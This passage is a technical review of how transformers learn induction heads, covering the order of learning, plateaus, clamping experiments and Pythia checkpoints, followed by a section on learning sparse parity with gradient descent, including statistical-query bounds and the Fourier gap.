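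Muşat and colleagues proved that $c$, $b$ and $a$ always reach one half in this order when the context is long enough. The time for $c$ grows in proportion to $N$, and the times for $b$ and $a$ in proportion to $N^2$. Solving the simplified equations gives approximate constants as well:

| Event | Time for large $N$ | With 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ reaches one half | $0.69\,N$ | 69 |
| $b$ reaches one half | $0.96\,N^2$ | 9,600 |
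| $a$ reaches one half | $1.7\,N^2$ | 17,000 |
| The head attends almost only to the correct label | $2.5\,N^2$ | 25,000 |

Under the theorem's definition, the head is present once all three numbers have reached one half, which is rather early. With 100 pairs and $a=\tfrac12$, the last label puts only 0.8% of its attention on its own item, compared with 0.5% at the start. The last row of the table matters more for the loss, and it is also quadratic. Learning finishes quickly because of the factor $e^a$. As $a$ grows, $b$ grows faster, which in turn makes $a$ grow faster. Before that, training $c$ lowers the squared error from 1 to only 0.995, and the error stays near that value for most of the remaining time.

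Doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the plateau about four times as long. The measured times did grow quadratically, but these runs shared most of the proof's assumptions, including zero initial weights and only three trainable numbers. Muşat and colleagues suggest that natural text may shorten the effective context, because repeated words tend to be close together.

### Top-down learning on text-like data

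Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues had found the same order in a task closer to language (*Birth of a Transformer*, 2023). They generated 256-character sequences using the frequencies of character pairs in Shakespeare, except for a few "trigger" characters. Within a sequence, each trigger was always followed by the same output character, which was chosen anew for every sequence. A model can memorize the ordinary pair frequencies, but it has to find a trigger's output earlier in the sequence. A two-layer transformer predicted the output characters with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

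To see which part was learned first, Bietti and colleagues simplified the network so that each part of the induction head had one trainable weight matrix, then froze some of the matrices at their random starting values for the first 300 steps. The attention matrices learned nothing unless the output matrix had learned first. The output matrix could learn the right associations while attention was still uniform, although this alone gave poor accuracy. It could learn them because, once a trigger has appeared, its output character is certain to be in the context, while other characters are no more common there than in other sequences.

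It was also easier to train the second layer with the first frozen than to train the first with the second frozen. Training both together seemed to work better than training either alone, perhaps because each layer improved the other's training signal. The first layer learned to look back one place much faster at early positions than at late ones, probably because the second layer needs only one earlier occurrence of the trigger, and the first occurrence usually comes early in the text.

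Their theorem shows that three gradient steps are enough in a simplified setting, first on the output matrix, then on the second layer, then on the first. Each part therefore supplies a usable gradient for the next. The theorem does not prove that a network training all three at once learns them in that order, so the freezing experiments are better evidence for the order. When all the layers trained together, the network learned the ordinary character pairs before the induction head.

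The training data affected how quickly different parts were learned. In-context learning was slower with fewer triggers, or only rare ones, apparently because the output matrix had fewer examples to learn from. Triggers that changed from sequence to sequence seemed to slow the attention matrices instead, because the second layer had to learn to match many more characters.

### A simpler solution can also cause delay

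In these tasks, what the network learns first is useful for the induction head, but *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) studies a case in which it seems to get in the way. Each training sequence came from a different Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. The chains had two or three possible tokens, and the network had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. The best solution is a *statistical induction head*, which predicts the next token according to how often each token followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

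The transformer started with uniform predictions and soon learned to predict each token according to its overall frequency in the context (the "unigram" solution). After a long plateau, it abruptly switched to using the frequencies of pairs of consecutive tokens (the "bigram" solution). When the next token depended on the previous two, a transformer with three heads per layer learned the unigram, bigram and trigram solutions in turn.

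Edelman and colleagues then changed the training data so that the overall frequencies carried no information. The transformer learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when they tested it on the original kind of data. They concluded that the unigram solution probably delays the bigram one. But the changed data may also have helped because, as they point out, such chains contain especially clear information about the bigram solution.

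A minimal model with two sets of weights suggests how the delay arises. The first set, $W$, plays the role of the second layer and is a table of how well the current token matches each possible token. The other set, $v$, plays the role of the first layer and determines how far back the model looks from each position. The bigram solution needs $W$ to match only identical tokens and $v$ to look back one place. With two possible tokens and all weights equal at the start, the first gradient step increases the entries of $W$ for identical tokens about four times as much as the others. But the same step pushes $v$ most strongly towards looking at the current position. The weight for looking back one place becomes the largest only after the second step, when $W$ has begun to match identical tokens.

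If the table is still nearly uniform when $v$ favours the current position, the model counts tokens, which is the unigram solution. A slow second layer therefore delays the first layer and also pushes it in the wrong direction. This is probably the main difference from Reddy's task, where guessing among the labels trains a classifier that the induction head still uses. Counting tokens instead trains a preference in the first layer that has to be reversed for the induction head to form.

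In the minimal model, the first layer comes to give more weight to tokens one, three or five places back, although only the token one place back is useful. In a chain that mostly repeats its current token, or mostly alternates between two, the token three places back is likely to be the same as the token one place back, so both positions receive similar gradients. As the minimal model predicted, the same pattern appeared in the full transformer, shortly before the loss fell.

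The minimal model explains the long plateau less well. It can represent the unigram solution but, unlike the transformer, spends little or no time near it during training. The proof that two gradient steps are enough also assumes that the data change between the steps, from ordinary chains to chains with uninformative frequencies. It therefore proves that this curriculum works in the minimal model, not that ordinary training takes two steps.

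### How much depends on the simplifications

The finding that the output weights are learned first has the broadest support, since Reddy, Muşat and colleagues, and Bietti and colleagues all found it with different data and losses. But it depends on the output weights starting out unrelated to the tokens. Many language models use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. Reddy notes that this "weight tying" could align the output weights with the tokens from the start and make the slow first phase unnecessary.

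Whether the previous-token head is learned last depends more on the task. In the tasks used by Reddy and by Muşat and colleagues, a record of the previous token is useful only to the second layer, but in ordinary text it has other uses. The proofs also assume zero or uniform initial weights, whereas random initial weights can put one part closer to its learned form than the others.

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extended the low-dimensional result to transformers with many layers and heads and to a wider class of tasks. They proved that training which starts inside the subspace stays there. In their experiments, training from an ordinary random start also moved towards the subspace, but they did not prove that it would. When several circuits could solve the task, the initialization determined which one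 the network learned, and a small change near a boundary between outcomes could change which one it learned. So even if the parts of one circuit are learned in a fixed order, that order doesn't determine which circuit the network will build.

The quadratic waiting time is probably the result least likely to carry over to other setups. It holds for plain gradient descent, and Adam's rescaled steps could weaken the dependence on $N$. Muşat and colleagues also merged each head's query and key weights into a single matrix. In a standard transformer these are separate matrices that are multiplied together, which adds another pair of mutually dependent parts to each head.

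The order is also hard to check from attention patterns. Edelman and colleagues found less clear evidence that the second layer is learned first in full transformers than in their minimal model. They point out that the second layer's attention depends on what the first layer supplies, so it can look very different from its final pattern even when the second layer's weights are almost right. In Reddy's experiments, the attention patterns of both layers appeared together at the jump, although the parameters behind them grew one after another in the reduced model. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), whose setting includes Reddy's task, likewise reports that the induction head emerged in a single phase. Checking the order in a real transformer therefore requires measuring the weights, or running experiments that hold one part fixed while the others learn.

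## Interventions on circuits during training, and evidence from language models

If the lack of a previous-token head delays learning of the rest of an induction head, a network given a perfect previous-token head from the first training step should learn the rest sooner. Singh and colleagues tested this by clamping parts of the circuit in their small two-layer transformer, which is given two labelled characters and must label a third.

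### Clamping the steps of an induction head

They divided the work of the circuit into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. That head copies what it finds into the current position.
3. A second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right subspaces of the residual stream ("routing").
4. The second-layer head matches its query to the key that holds the same item.
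5. The second-layer head copies the value at the matched position to the output.

Their clamps fix activations, the numbers a network computes for a given input, rather than weights. Fixing weights works badly because a first layer can write its records into many subspaces, and the initialization influences which ones it uses. An untrained second layer learned much faster on a trained first layer from the same initialization than on trained first layers from two other initializations.

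Singh and colleagues supplied matching by setting a second-layer head's attention to 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else. They supplied copying by using the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the network's output scores. They supplied the first layer by computing the second layer's attention as if each position held only the previous token. This last change makes the remaining steps a little easier than in a normal network, where each position's vector holds both the previous token and the position's own token.

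| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five steps | Abrupt transition, about 200,000 iterations long |
| Attention to the previous token (step 1) | Steps 2 to 5 | Much the same |
| The whole first layer (steps 1 and 2) | Steps 3 to 5 | Sharper transition, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying (step 5 and the value part of step 3) | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a transition of about 50,000 iterations |
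| First layer and copying | Query and key routing, step 4 | Close to a smooth exponential |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

The aim was to find pieces that are learned smoothly by themselves, as each vector is in the three-vector toy model once the other two are in place. The five steps form three subcircuits by this test. Steps 1 and 2 make up the previous-token subcircuit, step 4 and the routing of queries and keys make up the match subcircuit, and step 5 and the routing of values make up the copy subcircuit. Supplying copying shortened the transition by more than supplying the whole first layer did, although earlier accounts had mostly treated copying as easy and concentrated on matching.

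The second row of the table shows that a perfect attention pattern made almost no difference, probably because attending to the previous token is useless until the head also copies information about that token into its output. Learning became much slower when the clamp forced *every* first-layer head to attend to the previous token, because some of those heads normally help with copying and could no longer do so.

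In further runs, a clamped head attended more to the correct label than to the wrong one, but not exclusively. Copying took longer to learn when the head was less accurate, and the usual plateau returned when the head attended equally to both labels. This roughly matches the product model's prediction for when one of the two parts is only partly formed.

The full network went through the transition later when there were more classes of characters or more possible labels. Singh and colleagues found where each delay came from by clamping two subcircuits at a time. More classes slowed only matching, presumably because the comparison between query and key has to separate more items. More labels slowed only copying, presumably because the network has to carry each additional label correctly from input to output. When they supplied only the first layer, both changes caused delays and the two effects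 were hard to tell apart. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, though they did not test this.

### Handing a language model the previous token

Olsson and colleagues tried a related intervention on language models two years earlier. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Early in training, the drop was less than 0.15. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change left a visible bump in the total loss. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

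Some predictions got worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. The models became less accurate at predicting "Potter" because they now predicted "Dursley" again, which is the mistake one would expect from an induction head.

The coincidence in time could still have another cause. Olsson and colleagues themselves suggest that models may learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would make several mechanisms possible at once. They therefore changed the architecture so that each head's key at position $j$ became a mixture of the token's own key and its predecessor's,

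$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a trainable number and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. With these "smeared keys", one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than usual. Barez and colleagues explain why this is better evidence than removing an induction head from a finished model. Removal shows only that the finished model needs the head, whereas the smeared keys change how easily the circuit can form.

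In terms of the five steps, smeared keys replace the first layer's work and the routing of keys, and the model learns one number per head instead. Smeared keys therefore supply much more than the attention pattern that made no difference in the clamping experiments, so the two results are compatible. The effect was smaller in larger models, and Olsson and colleagues call their evidence for those models weak.

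### Slow learning inside the attention layer

Long plateaus can have causes other than mutual dependence. In *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) trained vision transformers on images with handwritten digits in the top-left and bottom-right quadrants and pictures of clothing in the other two. The network had to classify the top-right clothing if the digits were the same, and the bottom-left clothing if they were different. The loss covered only this final answer, so it didn't directly train the network to compare the digits.

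The transformers soon learned to classify clothing and then picked one of the two pictures at random, typically for at least 100 passes through the data (epochs). In seven of ten runs they eventually learned to compare the digits, on average at epoch 207. A convolutional network of similar size learned both steps straight away, so a two-step task supervised only at the end does not have to produce a plateau.

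Hoffmann and colleagues traced the delay to the softmax that turns attention scores into weights. A simple classifier could identify the digits from every layer of the stuck networks, so the necessary information was present. But the networks' attention over the digit regions was weak and nearly uniform, and in this state little gradient passes back through the softmax. The gradients for the query and key weights were three to ten times smaller than those for the value weights.

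To test this, they changed the softmax temperature, the number by which the network divides its attention scores. Lowering it from 8 to 1/3 focused attention more sharply, and all ten runs succeeded, on average at epoch 67. NormSoftmax, which divides the scores by their standard deviation whenever that is below the usual temperature, lowered the average to epoch 28. Enlarging the gradients of the query and key weights also helped, but on a harder version of the task, in which digits and clothing could swap places, it failed in all four runs, while NormSoftmax succeeded in three of four. NormSoftmax also made a sudden improvement happen earlier in RoBERTa, a language model trained on Wikipedia text.

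This doesn't show that the parts of the task are independent. Lowering the temperature from 8 to 1/3 multiplies every attention score by 24, as if the query and key weights had each started about five times larger. In the product model, larger starting weights also shorten the plateau. The experiment shows that the weak gradient is in the attention layer, but both explanations predict that lowering the temperature works.

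### Attention patterns in Pythia

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same bottleneck in Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints published throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random initializations of each. In one test, the models had to complete the second copy of a repeated sequence. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to do it, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, although the time varied widely between initializations of the same size.

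For each model, they took the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and the checkpoint before it. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt with one head's attention pattern replaced by its pattern from the later checkpoint. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer, then replaced the patterns of the top 16 together, which recovered most of the difference between the checkpoints. These heads included a previous-token head and a head that attended to the token to be copied, and both were necessary for the task. The same method worked for completing a split word, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence was the recipient.

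The earlier model therefore lacked the right attention patterns, but the rest of it was nearly good enough already. This agrees with the order in the small transformers, which learn their output weights before their attention. But the replacement supplied both patterns at once, so it doesn't show whether learning one depended on having the other. The method may also overstate the result somewhat, because the heads were chosen and tested on the same prompt. Across different prompts for the copying task, the sets of 16 heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for random choices.

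### When induction heads appear in pretraining

If induction heads wait for something, their timing should depend on how fast training provides it. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models with many combinations of batch size and context length and fitted the number of weight updates before induction heads began to form:

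$$\text{updates} \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in each. Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986. For Pythia's settings, 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Doubling the context length reduces the number of updates by about a third, although the model then reads about 30% more tokens before the heads appear.

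This seems to contradict Muşat and colleagues, who found that a longer context greatly delayed learning. Aoyama and colleagues explain that a longer stretch of natural text gives each update more tokens to learn from and contains more repeated word pairs, but also makes the right token harder to find. In their experiments, the first two effects appear to outweigh the third. In artificial tasks with a fixed number of useful repetitions, a longer context only makes the right token harder to find.

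Repetition also determines whether induction heads form. In artificial text based on natural word-pair statistics, the researchers varied how often the first token of an earlier pair reappeared and how reliably the same second token followed it. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. According to their fitted boundary, for induction heads to form, the same second token must follow about 37% of the time if such repeats make up 10% of tokens, and almost 90% of the time if they make up 1%.

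Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference to the formula, whereas Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned earlier. The two groups measured different things. The formula predicts when a head's attention starts to show the induction pattern, while the Pythia tests required the model to rank the correct token highest. Aoyama and colleagues saw accuracy improve somewhat later than attention, and this delay may be shorter in larger models.

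The published checkpoints of larger models are too far apart to show whether previous-token heads form before induction heads. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. At least three strong induction heads were present by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, 23 billion in OLMo 1B and 20 billion in OLMoE 1B-7B. The OLMoE figure is an upper limit because no earlier checkpoint exists. In Pythia and OLMoE, previous-token heads reached their milestone at the same checkpoint as the induction heads. In OLMo they reached it later, at 117 billion tokens, but the milestone required 30 such heads, far more than an induction head needs.

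Finished models provide modest evidence that induction depends on previous-token heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight of these heads from Pythia 1B lowered its accuracy on an artificial induction test from 4.05% to zero, while removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers did no harm. The evidence is only modest because accuracy was so low to begin with. Xu also found that, of all the heads that performed induction either when it first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third did so at both times. A circuit taken from a finished model may therefore be a poor guide to which components were useless without each other when the skill first appeared.

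Changing the training data can also change when a circuit forms. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), a transformer normally formed induction heads at about step 7,000. Giving examples of induction extra weight during a short window, such as steps 4,000 to 4,500, made the heads form as early as step 5,000. The extra weight helped most when it was added after the model's losses on different induction examples had begun to fall together, which suggests that the intervention works best once the circuit has partly formed.

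### Several circuits in succession

A model can also form several working circuits before it reaches the final one. *Beyond Induction Heads* extends Reddy's labelling task so that copying a label from the context is not enough. Each of three tasks assigns its own labels to the same 64 classes of items. The context shows four items with their labels under one task, and the network has to label a fifth item that is not among them, so it must work out which task applies.

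Accuracy rose in three phases. In the first, at 30% to 40% accuracy, the network ignored the context and chose among the labels it had memorized for the item. In the second, at about 75%, it also took into account which labels appeared in the context, but not which items they belonged to. In the third, at 100%, the first layer joined each label to its item, much as a previous-token head does, and the second layer collected the results.

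The middle circuit improves accuracy on its own, but it is not a necessary step. With 128 or 256 classes, networks went directly from the first phase to the third. The paper's analysis of a simpler version with two tasks explains why the middle phase disappears. Using only the labels gives 79% accuracy with 8 classes but 56% with 32, hardly better than guessing between the two tasks. To move from the middle circuit to the final one, the first layer has to replace its attention pattern, so the final circuit is not just the middle one with a part added.

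With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly because different heads developed different circuits in parallel. The attention patterns inside still changed abruptly.

### A rare pattern or a missing partner?

Baherwani and colleagues argue that most of the delay comes from the search for a sparse attention pattern, which picks out a few useful positions among many. If so, previous-token heads and induction heads are slow to form because each one's pattern is hard to find, rather than because each head needs the other. More heads should then help, since each is another chance to find the pattern. They did help in Baherwani and colleagues' synthetic tasks, and Singh and colleagues' network also learned faster with eight second-layer heads than with one.

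The main evidence comes from two artificial tasks. In one, a single-layer transformer reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 more. Each output bit records whether an odd number of three particular input bits are on. The loss fell in jumps, one output bit at a time, as attention settled on the right inputs. Following Gopalani and Hu, the researchers then added a constant to the attention scores of the correct positions, which eliminated the plateaus. Even with eight relevant bits per output, training finished in under 1,000 steps, whereas the ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000.

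A single-layer network has no earlier layer that must be learned first, but the parts of the task still depend on each other, because attending to only one or two of the three bits gives no information about the answer. The effect of sparsity also suggests that this dependence makes the task hard. With 32 input bits, the networks could learn outputs that depended on one bit or on all 32, but almost nothing in between. The one-bit case should have been among the hardest if the only difficulty were finding a rare position.

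The other task fits the search explanation better. The model is given successive rows of coloured cells and has to infer the rule that determines each cell's next colour from three neighbouring cells. The plateau grew with the length of the rows, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. Biasing attention towards the right cells cut the plateau to about 100 steps at any length. Making the computation deeper, by applying the rule several times between rows, did not lengthen the plateau. However, depth could still delay later learning, because the plateau counted as over once the loss fell below 1.3, only slightly better than the 1.39 from guessing among four colours.

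The results of the clamping experiments are hard to explain by search alone. Supplying the copy subcircuit, which contains no attention pattern, shortened the transition to a quarter of its length, while supplying a finished previous-token pattern had almost no effect. But those experiments used contexts of only five tokens, which left little to search through. The rows of cells had hundreds of tokens, so each group tested the conditions in which its own explanation matters most.

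The equations of Muşat and colleagues combine the two effects. A long context dilutes the signal for learning a sparse pattern, and the wait grows with the square of the context length because two untrained layers dilute the signal in turn. If the first layer were already trained, the wait should grow only in proportion to the context length. None of these studies tested this directly by clamping the first layer alone over a range of context lengths. Baherwani and colleagues also caution that their artificial tasks use fixed positions, and that patterns that depend on content, like those of induction heads, may behave differently.

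## Sparse parity: the case with no partial credit

The *sparse parity* problem is like the random-bit task of Baherwani and colleagues, but with only one output to learn. Each input consists of $n$ random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits at $k$ fixed positions are 1. The network has to learn which positions these are. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) compare the problem to a light bulb controlled by $k$ of $n$ switches, where flipping any of the $k$ switches turns the bulb on or off.

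With three hidden bits, the label depends on them as follows:

| First two hidden bits | Label if the third is off | Label if the third is on |
|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 1 |
| One on | 1 | 0 |
| Both on | 0 | 1 |

Every row contains one 0 and one 1, and the third bit is on half the time, so knowing the first two bits doesn't help predict the label. The same is true of any $k-1$ hidden bits, whatever the value of $k$. An induction head's parts give each other a faint signal from the start, but here a model that uses all the right bits except one does no better than a model that uses none. This holds only if the bits are random and independent. If they are on more often than off, smaller groups of hidden bits predict the label a little, and some curricula for parity use this.

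### Few examples, many candidates

With $n=50$ there are 19,600 possible sets of three hidden bits, 230,300 sets of four and 15,890,700 sets of six. A random example contradicts a wrong set half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong sets that remain. For $k=6$, about one wrong set remains after 24 examples, and the chance that any remain after 34 is below 0.1%. A few dozen examples are therefore enough to identify the hidden bits. The difficulty is computational, because checking the sets one by one takes a number of steps that grows like $n^k$.

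Baherwani and colleagues found that, with 32 input bits, transformers learned parities of one bit or of all 32 but almost none in between. This also fits the number of possible sets, since there are 32 sets of one bit and one set of all 32, but about 600 million sets of 16.

### What a learner can find out from averages

*Statistical query learning* is a model of algorithms that never look at individual examples. The algorithm chooses a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over all the data, accurate to within some tolerance $\tau$. Gradient descent roughly fits this description, because each entry of the gradient is an average over examples, which a finite batch only approximates.

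The lower bound for parity is easier to see if we write "off" as $+1$ and "on" as $-1$. The label $y$ is then the product of the hidden bits. If we multiply the products for the sets $\{1,2,3\}$ and $\{1,2,4\}$, bits 1 and 2 cancel, leaving $x_3x_4$, which is $+1$ as often as $-1$. The two parities therefore agree on exactly half of all inputs, even though they share two of their three bits. Any two different parities are uncorrelated in the same way.

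Any query can be split into a part that ignores the label and a part $y\,h(x)$ that uses it, where $h$ lies between −1 and 1. If $S$ is the hidden set and $\chi_S$ the product of its bits, only the average of $\chi_S(x)\,h(x)$ carries information about $S$. Since the parities are uncorrelated, these averages satisfy

$$\sum_S \big(\mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\,h(x)]\big)^2 \le 1 .$$

At most $1/\tau^2$ sets can therefore have an average larger than $\tau$. For every other set, an answer that contains no information at all is still within the tolerance. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the same intuition, one query can noticeably test only about $1/\tau^2$ of the possibilities. The number of queries $Q$ must then satisfy, up to a constant that depends on $k$,

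$$\frac{Q}{\tau^2} \gtrsim n^k .$$

When the hidden set contains six of 50 bits, a query with a tolerance of 0.1 rules out at most 100 possible sets, so it takes about 159,000 queries to cover them all. A tolerance of 0.01 reduces this to about 1,600 queries, but measuring an average ten times more precisely takes about a hundred times as many examples.

Each example contributes to all $n$ entries of a first-layer neuron's gradient at once, so *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) translates the bound of $n^k$ queries into $n^{k-1}$ examples. It also reports a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks of fixed size need about $n^{k-1}$ steps on fresh examples. Researchers have proved this for some noisy versions of gradient descent.

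### Gaussian elimination and noisy labels

An algorithm that can use individual examples does much better, as long as every label is correct. Write the bits as 0 and 1 again, and let $s_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ is hidden and 0 if not. Each example then gives a linear equation,

$$s_1x_1+s_2x_2+\dots+s_nx_n = y \pmod 2 .$$

Slightly more than $n$ random examples usually determine all the unknowns, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations in about $n^3$ operations, regardless of the number of hidden bits, $k$. For $n = 50$, that is roughly 125,000 operations.

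Elimination adds equations together, which also adds their errors. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a sum of 25 equations is correct only about 54% of the time, because each equation multiplies the advantage over guessing by 0.9. With noisy labels, the problem appears to be hard for every kind of algorithm. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) states that no known algorithm learns a sparse noisy parity in time $n^{o(k)}$, that is, with an exponent that grows more slowly than $k$.

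Gradient descent normally can't use the shortcut, because it averages over examples rather than adding them modulo 2. However, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) notes that it can solve parities with very precise gradients and a network built for the purpose. The lower bound therefore requires some limit on precision. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) models SGD as rounding each example's contribution to a fixed number of binary digits. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) says it is still an open question whether the same limit applies to ordinary SGD, which processes individual examples. Barak and colleagues' experiments do suggest that ordinary networks are not implicitly performing elimination, because the networks still found the hidden bits when 49% of the labels were flipped at random.

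### Ordinary networks do learn it

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on sparse parities with 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four were hidden. Some were two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden neurons. Others were single neurons with a zigzag or sine-shaped activation function, or "PolyNets", which multiply $k$ linear functions together. They varied the loss, the random initialization and the batch size, which ranged from 1 to 1,024, and used fresh examples at every step so the networks had nothing to memorize.

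In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the four learning rates. Transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16 examples. Almost all the networks had a long plateau, then improved rapidly. The number of steps grew roughly as $n^{ck}$ for a constant $c$, which is the form of the lower bound, although the exponent got worse on larger problems.

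These step counts don't rule out luck. With 30 bits and four hidden, there are only 27,405 sets, so a program that tried one set per step would also finish within 100,000 steps. Perhaps SGD wanders about at random until it happens to hit on the right bits. Barak and colleagues found several reasons to reject this:

- A random search is as likely to succeed on its first attempt as on any other attempt that it reaches. In a million training runs, none succeeded near the beginning.
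- Runs that started from the same initial weights took similar times even when they saw different examples. The initialization accounted for most of the variation, not the random batches.
- A thousand random searches in parallel should finish about a thousand times sooner. Networks with up to three million neurons gained nothing like this, and the time levelled off as width increased.
- The initial weights have no preference for functions of only a few bits. A random search through weights should take a time exponential in $n$, however small $k$ is.

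### The Fourier gap

If SGD isn't searching at random, there must be some signal in the gradient. Barak and colleagues found it by looking at a single neuron whose incoming weights all start at 1, with an odd number of inputs. The neuron outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, and the loss is $-y$ times the output. The average slope for weight $i$ is then

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}\{x_1+\dots+x_n>0\}\right],$$

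where the last factor is 1 if most of the bits are $+1$, and 0 otherwise.

If bit $i$ is hidden, $x_i$ is also a factor of $y$ and cancels, so $y\,x_i$ is the product of the other $k-1$ hidden bits. If bit $i$ is irrelevant, $y\,x_i$ is a product of $k+1$ bits. The slope therefore measures how strongly a majority vote among all the bits correlates with a product of $k-1$ or $k+1$ of them. For small $k$, the correlation with the shorter product is stronger. These correlations are Fourier coefficients of the majority function, and the difference in their sizes is the *Fourier gap*.

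The known formula for the coefficients gives these values for 51 inputs:

| Hidden bits $k$ | Slope on a hidden bit | Slope on any other bit | Examples until the noise is as small as the hidden bit's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 160 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 380,000 |
| 6 | 0.00007 | 0.000008 | 93 million |

The slopes are absolute values. The first gradient already shows which bits are hidden, but the signal is too small to distinguish from noise in a batch of ordinary size. In general, the gap shrinks as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so detecting it takes about $n^{k-1}$ examples.

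With small batches, the evidence accumulates in the weights. Each step moves a weight mostly at random, with a slight push in a consistent direction. Over $t$ steps, the random part grows in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$ and the consistent part in proportion to $t$, so the consistent part eventually dominates. The push can also get stronger. In a neuron with a sine activation, Barak and colleagues saw the Fourier gap widen during training, though their theory doesn't explain why.

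One version of the PolyNet has exactly this feedback. It divides the inputs into $k$ blocks with one hidden bit in each, and multiplies together one linear function per block. The average slope on each hidden bit's weight is, up to sign, the product of the other $k-1$ hidden bits' weights, and the average slope on every other weight is zero. This is the product model with $K=k$. If we scale the weights so that each linear function has an output of ordinary size, each hidden bit's weight starts at about $\sqrt{k/n}$, which corresponds to the small starting value $\varepsilon$. Barak and colleagues proved that for three or more hidden bits and large $n$, the network spends almost all of its training time with an error above 49%, even with noise-free gradients.

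For a standard two-layer network, a width exponential in $k$ but independent of $n$ is provably enough. The proof requires initial weights of $\pm1$, an even $k$, and batches of about $n^k$ examples, which are large enough to reveal the hidden bits in a single step. Odd values of $k$ require a bias term in the neurons, because the majority function has no correlation with products of an even number of bits. Training with a batch size of 1 worked in the experiments, but the theorem does not cover it. For other random initializations, the gaps computed for 15 bits were often about as large as those of the majority function.

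### Progress in the weights

Since the consistent pushes add up, the weights should show progress before the loss does. Barak and colleagues measured the largest change in any weight since the start of training,

$$\max_i\,|w_i(t)-w_i(0)| .$$

This number rose throughout the plateau, clearly faster than it did when the network trained on pure noise. The loss began to fall only after the weights on the hidden bits had become larger than all the others.

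The plateau in learning parity can be avoided. In networks with 1,000 neurons that each raise their input to the power $k$, the error fell steadily from the start when the batches were large. Networks of the same width with the usual ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, had a plateau at every batch size.

A further experiment shows that layers can depend on each other to learn. The neurons square their input, so one hidden layer can multiply at most two bits, and a parity of four bits needs two hidden layers. When the first layer is trained separately, its gradient is exactly zero because products of two bits are uncorrelated with the label. When all the layers were trained together, the first layer received a useful gradient through the second, and all ten runs succeeded within 20,000 steps.

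### Paying with width, examples or steps

The lower bound limits the total effort but leaves open how to divide it up. Edelman, Goel and colleagues rewrote it to make this explicit. For a network with $r$ parameters trained for $t$ steps on gradients with errors of up to $\tau$, there is always some hidden set for which

$$\text{chance of having learned anything} \;\le\; \frac{2\,r\,t}{\tau^2\binom{n}{k}},$$

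if the errors take the worst possible form. The precision $1/\tau^2$ corresponds roughly to the number of examples. A bigger network, more examples, more steps or more attempts can therefore all stand in for one another, at least in principle.

They then showed how a wider network can learn from fewer examples. Each neuron starts out connected to only $s$ randomly chosen inputs. If those include all the hidden bits, the neuron faces a problem with $s$ inputs instead of $n$, so it needs far fewer examples to detect them. A wider network has more such neurons. With 50 bits, four of them hidden, and ten inputs per neuron, only about one neuron in 1,100 is connected to all four hidden bits, but the number of examples it needs is smaller by a factor of roughly $5^3=125$.

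In about 200,000 training runs with fixed data sets, wider networks succeeded more often, with fewer examples and in fewer steps. This is compatible with the weak effect of width that Barak and colleagues saw on fresh data, since even a neuron with lucky starting weights needs many steps to accumulate its signal. When the data set was barely large enough, the networks first memorized it and found the hidden bits only much later, a delay called grokking. Wide networks and sparse starting connections also tended to help on 16 classification tasks with real tabular data.

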